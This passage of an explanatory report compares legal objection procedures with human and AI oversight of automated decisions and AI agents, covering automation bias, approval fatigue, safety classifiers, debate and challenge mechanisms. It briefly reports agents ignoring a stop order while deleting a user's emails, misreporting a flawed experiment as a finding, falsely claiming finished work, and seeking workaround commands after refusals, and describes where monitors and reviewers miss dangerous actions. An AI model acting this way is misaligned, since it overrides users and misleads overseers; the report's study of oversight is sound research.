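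The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of an automated process. The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions already required a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown its staff played more than a symbolic part in those decisions.

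To contest a score, a person also needs to know what to contest. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as too low. The Court of Justice announced in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that an explanation of the decision must enable the customer to understand and challenge it.

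The Court held that the company must describe which personal data it used and how, and that a mathematical formula is not a sufficient explanation. The company might do this by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. If it considers any of the information a trade secret, it must submit that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. This is much more than the catalogue number on a German payment order, but a customer can't find a mistake in her credit score without knowing what went into it.

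### The omnibus proposal for the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part would have rewritten Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and warned that human intervention could become a formality.

The member states were also unconvinced, and their first compromise draft dropped the change, EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus*. A second draft from April 2026, which the Council of the EU explained in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but clarified the exception for contracts. Under that exception, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would let a finance company automate more of its refusals, but customers would keep the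 right to contest them.

None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had its own position. In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv wrote in *Digital Omnibus* that disagreements within Parliament's largest group had halted its talks.

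### The United Kingdom's more permissive rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, counts this change among the most significant departures from EU data protection law since Brexit.

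A British finance company can now usually let a program refuse a customer instalments without first showing that automation is necessary or that the customer agreed to it. But the company must tell her about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it.

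The British reform resembles Germany's 1977 reform, in which parliament dropped a check before the decision and relied more on the defendant's reaction. But in Germany the defendant's objection voids the order, while the British customer gets only a review by the company that refused her. Since 19 June 2026 she has also been able to complain under a new statutory data protection procedure, which Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* mentions among the later parts of the reform. The organisation must acknowledge her complaint within 30 days, but the refusal remains in force in the meantime.

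### A right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, job applicants or benefit claims. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

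Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took a real part. But it does not give anyone a right to a new decision. Recital 171, reproduced by Springlex, describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights, so anyone who wants to contest the decision must rely on a right in some other law. For example, a job applicant might use the explanation to bring a discrimination claim.

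The European Union's omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is separate from the stalled GDPR proposal and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the main obligations for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but does not mention Article 86. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates. On this reading, the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

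It is less clear whether anyone can rely on the right to an explanation yet, because the postponed part includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duty to tell people when such a system is involved in a decision about them. Until December 2027, someone could therefore have the right without learning that a high-risk system was involved.

Under a transitional rule, the act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A bank that keeps using an unchanged credit-scoring program from 2026 might never have to give an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR.

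| Right | What an objection obtains | The decision in the meantime | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German payment order | The order lapses; a trial if a party asks for one | Cannot be enforced after an objection in the first period | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A second look by the same organisation | Stands | In force unchanged; amendment under negotiation |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A second look by the same organisation | Stands | In force since February 2026 |
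| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | Stands | Date not postponed; practical effect uncertain |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A second look by the platform | Stands | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | A non-binding opinion from an outside body | Stands | In force |

### Appeals against online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers far more decisions than these other laws. Online platforms make billions of decisions a year to remove, hide or restrict content, mostly with software. The DSA requires them to give the affected user a reason and to disclose whether they used automated means.

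Under Article 20, a user has at least six months to complain to the platform electronically and free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds, and it may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Article 23 lets the platform, after a warning, stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. A similar exclusion of repeat abusers would suit payment orders, but here the platform imposes it while being a party to the dispute.

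According to European Commission figures, users had contested about 165 million decisions through these internal systems by early 2026. Platforms reversed about 30 per cent, or roughly 50 million. Few procedures have corrected so many decisions in response to objections. A complaint takes only a few clicks, so many people probably complain about correct decisions, which lowers the share of complaints that succeed.

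A user can also take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21, with or without complaining to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies, which normally have 90 days to decide. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, while the platform pays the body's fees even if the platform wins, unless the user acted in obvious bad faith. The user therefore avoids the risk of court costs that a German defendant faces. But while the platform must take part in good faith, it does not have to follow the decision.

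In the first half of 2025, the out-of-court bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and they overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. The higher rate could mean that independent reviewers find errors that a platform's own staff miss, or that people with stronger cases are more likely to go to an outside body. These bodies handled a tiny number of cases compared with the number of internal complaints, so the difference is only limited evidence about internal review.

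Some of these successes resemble default judgments. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, published its first transparency report in September 2025. It had ruled against the platforms in more than three quarters of about 1,500 decisions, including cases that users won without any examination of the post because the platform had failed to supply it. A party can also lose by not responding in a payment-order procedure, but here the party that didn't respond was the more powerful one.

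### Trials and reviews of a machine's answer

None of these rights gives the customer the equivalent of an objection to a German payment order, after which the defendant can get a fresh hearing where the claimant must prove its claim. A person reviewing a credit refusal usually starts with the machine's decision already in the file and asks whether there is a reason to change it.

This matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 100 customers contest their bills from a garage. The evidence shows that the garage is right in 40 cases and that the customer is right in 30, and in the other 30 nobody can establish what happened. In a trial, a judge who reads the evidence correctly rules against the garage in the unclear cases because it has not proved its claim, so 60 customers win. If a reviewer also reads the evidence correctly but changes a decision only when the customer shows that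 it is wrong, 30 customers win.

An objection can lead to a fresh review without a trial. German tax offices may issue fully automated assessments, and a taxpayer has one month to object. If the taxpayer objects, the office must re-examine the whole case. But an objection does not suspend payment, and the office may raise the tax after warning the taxpayer. The risk of a higher tax bill could deter people who have found one error but are unsure about the rest of their return.

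The burden of proof is also harder to shift in some cases. The garage claims money from its customer, so it makes sense for the garage to prove the debt. A loan applicant is asking the bank for something, and the bank would take on bad loans if it had to approve every application it could not prove unsound. A decision to cut off an existing benefit or close an account is closer to the garage's claim. The payment-order procedure suggests that an organisation should have to justify such a decision afresh when the person contests it.

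### How strongly reviewers follow machines

A reviewer may follow a machine even when the rules call for independent judgment, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was wrong for 12 of the mammograms.

When the advice was right, all the radiologists did about equally well. Inexperienced ones chose the correct category in 79.7 per cent of cases and very experienced ones in 82.3 per cent. When the advice was wrong, these rates fell to 19.8 and 45.5 per cent, so even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time. In practice, an AI system may make errors that are easier or harder to notice than the ones the researchers chose.

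Training did not solve the problem for doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 of these doctors into two groups and had them diagnose six written cases. One group could consult ordinary answers from ChatGPT, while the other saw answers with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent on average, and the second about 73 per cent. Since only half of the cases came with wrong answers, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large.

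In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study of bias in hiring and lending. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received recommendations from one of two AI systems, one that discriminated and one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

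The fair system reduced gender bias in decisions, but the participants' own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the study concluded that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. This is an obstacle for any internal review, because a reviewer may notice an unfair decision and still regard it as good for the employer.

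Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment in which 528 people chose among job applicants with simulated AI advice. With neutral advice or none, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Each recommendation concerned plausible candidates, and the bias became visible only across many decisions, so participants had little reason to suspect a problem. For the same reason, an objection to a single decision is a poor way to expose this kind of error.

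These participants were all checking advice on new cases, not reviewing objections. Someone who reviews an objection knows that at least one person considers the decision wrong, and may have a letter explaining why. This could make the reviewer more alert. It could also have little effect if most objections fail and the reviewer comes to expect the next one to fail too.

### What deference does to the overturn rate

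Deferential reviewers also make the original decisions look better than they are. Suppose again that people contest 50,000 decisions, half of which are wrong, and that reviewers overturn 5 per cent of the right ones. If they also overturn 80 per cent of the wrong ones, the published overturn rate is 42.5 per cent. If they overturn only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, about the rate at which the inexperienced radiologists resisted wrong advice, the published rate falls to 12.5 per cent.

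Under the reviewers with the lower figure, 20,000 people with a justified objection lose, compared with 5,000 under the better reviewers. An organisation might still take the lower figure as proof that its AI system is accurate. High overturn rates, such as those in Medicare Advantage, at least show that reviewers are willing to disagree with the first decision.

### Asking reviewers to decide first

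One remedy is to make reviewers form their own opinion before they see the machine's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs with 199 participants. The designs reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations alone did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so an organisation that chose its review software by user satisfaction would probably pick a less effective one.

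Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists examining X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Deciding first may therefore make reviewers defer less to the machine but cling more to their own first impression.

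This drawback is easier to accept for contested decisions than for routine ones. An objection is already some evidence against the machine's decision, and usually few enough people object that reviewers can spend more time on each case. Hiding the machine's answer is difficult, though, because an objection to a refusal tells the reviewer what the machine decided. An organisation could mix contested refusals with randomly chosen approvals, so that the reviewer would not know the original outcome of any file. It could take the approvals from the random audits it needs anyway.

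Machine assistance does not always make a review worse. The tool that helped law students check debt-buyer files from Los Angeles quoted the relevant passages, so a student could compare its answer with the document. A credit score comes with no such passages for the reviewer to check.

### Green's critique of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that required or encouraged human involvement in government decisions. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that the evidence does not support any of these approaches, because people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies depend on.

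Green argued that human review often fails and that policies requiring it also give a false sense of security. A government agency or its supplier can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on an employee who had little time or information and no influence over the algorithm's design.

Green proposes instead that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and present evidence that the planned human oversight works, before introducing it. The public should then be able to review the proposal, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For contested decisions, the agency could gather some of this evidence by mixing decisions it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' caseload and counting how many they correct.

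Some evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reported cases to investigate. A technical fault had made their software show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, they had other information about the families.

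*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. But where humans alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. This suggests that reviewers help most when they have information that the system did not.

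An objection can supply that. The customer may send a receipt, or explain that the unpaid loan on her record belongs to someone with the same name. Green's critique applies more strongly to an employee who approves a stream of recommendations while looking at the same data the machine used. It still applies to contested cases if the organisation gives reviewers four minutes per case or judges them by how rarely they change a decision.

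In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) agree that lawmakers often add a human without thinking through what that person can do, but they argue that correcting errors is only one possible purpose. A human may also be there to explain a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down or treat the affected person with respect. A rule should state which of these purposes the human is meant to serve, because an employee who listens patiently to the garage's customer may do nothing to correct her credit score.

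The AI Act partly reflects the research on deference. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard the output. The omnibus postponed this requirement to December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. The trained doctors in Pakistan presumably knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes but still followed many of them, so awareness alone may not be enough. Article 14 does not require the system to withhold its answer until the reviewer has reached their own.

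## Who can object to what an AI agent does

A loan applicant knows when a bank turns her down, and she has a reason to contest it. Many of an AI agent's actions don't affect anyone so obviously. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. It may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, and most of them are commands to a computer.

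Suppose the garage gives an agent access to its email, its bank account and the code of its booking website. In one morning, the agent orders brake pads for 600 euros, reminds a customer to pay a bill, and changes how the website stores phone numbers. To do this, it also reads some old customer messages.

| The agent's action | Who could recognise a mistake | How that person would learn of it | Whether the garage can undo it |
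|---|---|---|---|
| Orders brake pads | The mechanic | The delivery | Usually, by returning them |
| Sends a reminder for a bill already paid | The customer | The reminder | Only by apologising |
| Changes the website's code | A programmer | Reading the change | Yes, but not a leak that has already happened |
| Reads customers' messages | The customers who wrote them | Probably never | No |

The defendant in a payment-order case knows whether the claim is right, receives the notice and loses money if the claim is wrongly upheld. When an AI agent acts, one person may know whether the action is right, another may receive the notice, and a third may be harmed by a mistake. This comparison is an inference, since research on AI agents does not cover debt procedures.

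### Users who approve almost everything

The most obvious person to object is the user who gave the agent its task. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention. They could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to an isolated part of the computer, which takes work to set up, or by switching the prompts off.

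Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

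The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own files, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. But independent studies also found that people often approve actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. For the other developers the figure was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because they used agents more, although the pattern remained when the researchers accounted for how often and for how long the developers had used agents.

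People outside the software industry do not seem to be much stricter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of those seven. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many would consider helpful and 30 of 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32 per cent.

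In another of Yan's groups, a model first sorted the actions and referred only ten to each participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46 per cent of the time.

### Approving each action or objecting in time

When the user does nothing, an agent that needs approval waits, while an agent whose actions stand unless someone objects goes ahead, either immediately or after a deadline.

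Replacing approval with objection saves an agent's user less work than the German courts' experience might suggest. The courts send out millions of payment orders, but a typical defendant has to read only one, whereas an agent's user receives every notice. If the agent takes 200 actions in a day and the user spends ten seconds reading about each, that takes about 33 minutes whether the user has to approve actions or only object to them. At the rejection rate for Claude Code, the user would stop six of the 200. The objection rule saves time only if the user leaves some notices unread, and those may include the six actions the user would have stopped.

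Experienced users of Claude Code have moved from approval towards something like objection. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent work without any approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The share of the agent's turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5 to around 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

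This is plausible, but most interruptions seem to be about getting the task done. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers named a misunderstood task as a main reason for stepping in, and 34 per cent named a risky or destructive command. A user who is watching for slow progress may still miss a command that exposes customers' phone numbers.

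Users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent shows them for a whole task, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. A plan is closer to a payment order because it is a single document about something the user knows, which is what they wanted done. Some of these rejections are probably requests for improvement, and an approved plan does not show every command that will follow. Still, the difference suggests that people can object well if they are asked rarely enough and about things they know.

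In Yan's experiment, a third group set rules in advance and blocked fewer excessive actions than the people who decided on every action. The group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were shown. Some participants joined this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

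For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that a system should not treat it as a lasting preference. They also recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, when a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent can look for another command with the same effect.

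Something outside the agent must also enforce the right to object. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A German claimant cannot ignore an objection in this way, because only the court can issue the enforcement order.

### People who never hear of the action

When the garage's agent sends a customer a reminder, the garage is in the claimant's position and the customer is in the defendant's. If the bill is wrong, the garage may profit from the mistake. A user who carefully approves every action is therefore a poor substitute for the person the action affects.

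The person an agent harms often doesn't find out. A court has to serve a payment order on the debtor before the order can take effect, but an agent can read a customer's messages without anyone telling her. If there is a record, it may be only in the garage's own files. Only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. Other harm reaches people too late or too indirectly for them to trace it. A customer whose phone number leaked from the website in March may get fraudulent calls in June, and is unlikely to suspect the garage.

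Anthropic's figures on oversight do not establish whether the people affected by an agent's actions can object to them. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, 73 per cent appeared to involve a human in some way, but that person usually works for the company that built the agent or is its customer. In one of the riskier groups of actions, agents retrieved medical records for whoever asked, and the figures do not show whether the patients knew.

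The garage could notify everyone its agent affects. This works for a reminder, which has one recipient. For a website change, the garage would have to write to all its customers about something few of them could judge, and they would presumably stop reading after a few such letters. Where people can't recognise an error, it may be better to let someone object on their behalf, as doctors do for patients in Medicare Advantage. The representative would need access to the agent's records, which companies may be reluctant to give.

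### Another model as the opponent

A second AI model can read every notice without tiring. In August 2026, Anthropic made this kind of review, called "auto mode", the default for several Claude Code plans. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems other than the user's. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

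The classifier decides alone in most cases. In AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the one that seems right. The judge is a human or a weaker model, and may know less than the systems under review. Irving and colleagues hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to attack.

Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) describes a version in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation. The other either accepts the result or points to one step that it claims does not follow from the earlier ones, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of *m* steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits of information. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits, most of which give the location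 of the alleged error.

Suppose the garage's agent claims that a customer still owes 600 euros after two years of repairs and part payments, and lists every entry in her account. An opposing model flags the entry for 14 May, where the agent left out a payment of 150 euros. The garage owner compares this entry with the bank statement and does not have to check the others. In a German trial, too, the court normally takes evidence only on facts that the parties dispute.

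The calculation is easier than most decisions because each step is either right or wrong. When a step depends on human judgment, different people may answer differently. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues for this case. At each step, one debater estimates how likely a "yes" would be, and the other can stop the debate if the estimate looks wrong. The judge then samples answers for that step alone. The number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but the formula requires millions if *K*, which measures how sensitive the result is to small errors, equals 1. The protocol therefore offers a mathematical guarantee but is hardly a practical way to consult people.

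A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into so many plausible parts that the opponent cannot find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore has the opponent only estimate how likely claims are to be true, while the debater who made them chooses which to examine further. This lets the opponent express doubt without locating the error, somewhat as a German defendant can object to a payment order without giving reasons.

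### What the debate experiments found

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments that asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and the rest with a false one. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

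Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer brought no improvement. Even after debate, people were wrong more than four times in ten, on questions where guessing would be right half the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3 per cent.

The results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. In some panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

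*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic improved the judgments in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

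A single independent critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This suggests a one-round procedure for agents in which one model acts, another objects or stays silent, and a third party checks any objection. The critic must be free to agree, because if it always has to oppose, the mere fact that it objects is no evidence that the action was wrong.

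### When both models miss the same error

Shared blind spots can greatly reduce the protection a second model adds. Suppose two models each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of errors get past both. If the second model misses 80 per cent of the errors the first missed, 8 per cent get past both.

People and models can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped six of those 116, or about 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of all the commands. The numbers are small, but the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so using both would have caught only slightly more than the classifier alone.

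Models may also rate their own work too highly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. This combination is awkward for an agent's user, because a model that cannot see why the human version is better will not object when a copy of itself produces the worse one.

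The preference varies in strength. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, let four models accept or reject corrections to their own drafts. A program had confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that the correction fixed it. The models showed little or no preference for their own text. The two findings are compatible, because it is much clearer whether a draft follows a checkable instruction than whether a chart communicates well. They suggest using a model of the same family to check rules and amounts, and someone else for matters of judgment.

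### Challenge periods with deposits

Some blockchain systems pay people to object. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, and it becomes slow and expensive if all of them repeat every calculation. In an "optimistic" system, one operator does the calculations elsewhere and posts the result, which becomes final if nobody challenges it in time. On Arbitrum and Optimism, two large systems built on the Ethereum blockchain, people who withdraw money through the standard route wait about a week to allow time for challenges.

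Anyone who posts a result has to put down a deposit, and so does anyone who challenges it. The two sides narrow the dispute by repeatedly dividing the calculation and finding the part where their results diverge. If the calculation has a million steps, halving it about 20 times leaves a single step. The blockchain runs that step itself to determine who was right. The loser forfeits their deposit, and the winner can receive part of it.

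Anyone can object to a posted result, unlike a payment order, because all the data are public. The deposit deters false results as well as objections made only to gain time. But if the garage's customers had to pay it, it would also deter those with a good case, as a fee would. An organisation could require deposits only from professional checkers and let affected people object free of charge.

An AI agent has no money of its own, so its operator would have to provide the deposit, much as a claimant answers for a false declaration to a German court. A blockchain can settle whether a calculation is correct, but not whether an email was tactless or a purchase sensible.

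### The verifier's dilemma

A checker who is rewarded only for finding errors loses money when errors are rare, because every check costs money. If everyone stops checking as a result, nothing prevents errors or fraud. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma.

Let *p* be the chance that a result is wrong, *q* the chance that a checker notices the error, *R* the reward for finding it, and *C* the cost of one check. Checking pays only if

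*pqR* > *C*.

Suppose a check takes a person four minutes and costs 2 euros, a checker notices 80 per cent of errors, and the reward is 500 euros.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Average reward per check | Gain or loss per check | Reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €4.00 | €2.00 | €250 |
| 1 in 200 | €2.00 | €0 | €500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | €0.40 | −€1.60 | €2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | €0.04 | −€1.96 | €25,000 |

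The reward for reporting an error has to grow as an agent becomes more reliable. It also has to grow with the number of checkers, because only the first to report an error receives it. If ten equally good checkers compete, each earns on average a tenth of the amounts in the table.

An operator who cheats responds to how much checking there is. When fraud falls below one in 200, checking becomes unprofitable, so checkers leave and fraud becomes attractive again. In this example, the fraud rate would tend to hover around one in 200 rather than fall to zero. An agent's honest mistakes do not respond to these incentives. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, profit-seeking checkers have no reason to start, so every error stands.

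The operator can plant errors and pay people for finding those too. With one real error in 1,000 actions, four planted ones raise the rate to one in 200, so checking breaks even. A checker who examines all 1,000 actions finds four of the five errors on average and earns 2,000 euros, which equals the cost of the work. The planted errors give people a reason to check, but the operator pays for every check. It could instead pay for the same amount of work directly, or limit the checks to a random sample.

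The garage's customer largely avoids the dilemma because she already knows whether the garage repaired her car. If she values a moment's thought at 10 cents and a wrong bill would cost her 600 euros, checking the bill is worthwhile even if only one in 5,000 is wrong. An agent's user has no such memory to check 200 commands against, because the agent chose them itself. Finding out whether the 143rd was right means doing some of the work the user wanted to delegate.

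### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

A German court can cancel a payment order, and the garage can be made to return any money it has already collected. But some of an agent's actions can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message that the recipient then reads. These may be rare, since only 0.8 per cent of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could carry out 992 immediately and hold the other eight until someone approved them.

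It would have to recognise the eight irreversible actions, however. Claude estimated the 0.8 per cent from individual actions, without the wider context. Yan tested a program that used tools' descriptions to sort them by their likely consequences. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a user had forbidden. At that rate, about one of the eight actions would go through every day, though the test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so ordinary ones may be easier to sort. Holding doubtful cases too would catch more irreversible actions but interrupt the user more often.

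Speed is a harder problem for objection than for approval. A German defendant has two weeks to react, but the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and later actions build on earlier ones. By the time someone objects to the change in the garage's website, the agent may have rewritten the rest of the site around it. Programmers have a partial solution, which is to let the agent work on a copy for as long as it needs and allow time for objections only before the copy replaces the original. Emails and payments can wait in a queue, though this slows the agent down. When the agent has to act urgently, for example to fend off an attack on the website, even an hour's delay may be too long.

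Claimants in court also make more varied errors than copies of one model do. If 1,000 garages use the same agent, all of them may send reminders on the same day for bills already paid. This can make objection more effective, because one justified complaint could lead the developer to correct all the cases, as six test cases did for the British rail passengers. If each of 1,000 customers independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is above 99.99 per cent. But if customers can't recognise the error, none of them will object to it. The developer also has to notice that the complaint concerns more than one garage, which is difficult if every garage handles its own complaints.

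Finally, an agent may write the notice that people rely on when they decide whether to object, and that notice can mislead them even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 41 per cent often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. In both cases, someone who reads only the agent's summary has no reason to object.

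When Germany introduced official forms in 1977, creditors no longer chose the wording of notices. An operator could similarly have a separate program, rather than the agent, write the notice from the record of what the agent did, including the recipient, the amount and the files affected. This would correct a false claim that the agent had sent no emails. It would be less useful against a bad interpretation, since a record of GPT-6 Astra's experiment would list the output limit without showing that it was too low. An accurate notice also doesn't guarantee a good decision. In Yan's experiment, participants read plain descriptions that a researcher had prepared, yet a third of those who decided on every action let the assistant read private messages it didn't need to see.

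## An escalation procedure for an AI system, with numbers

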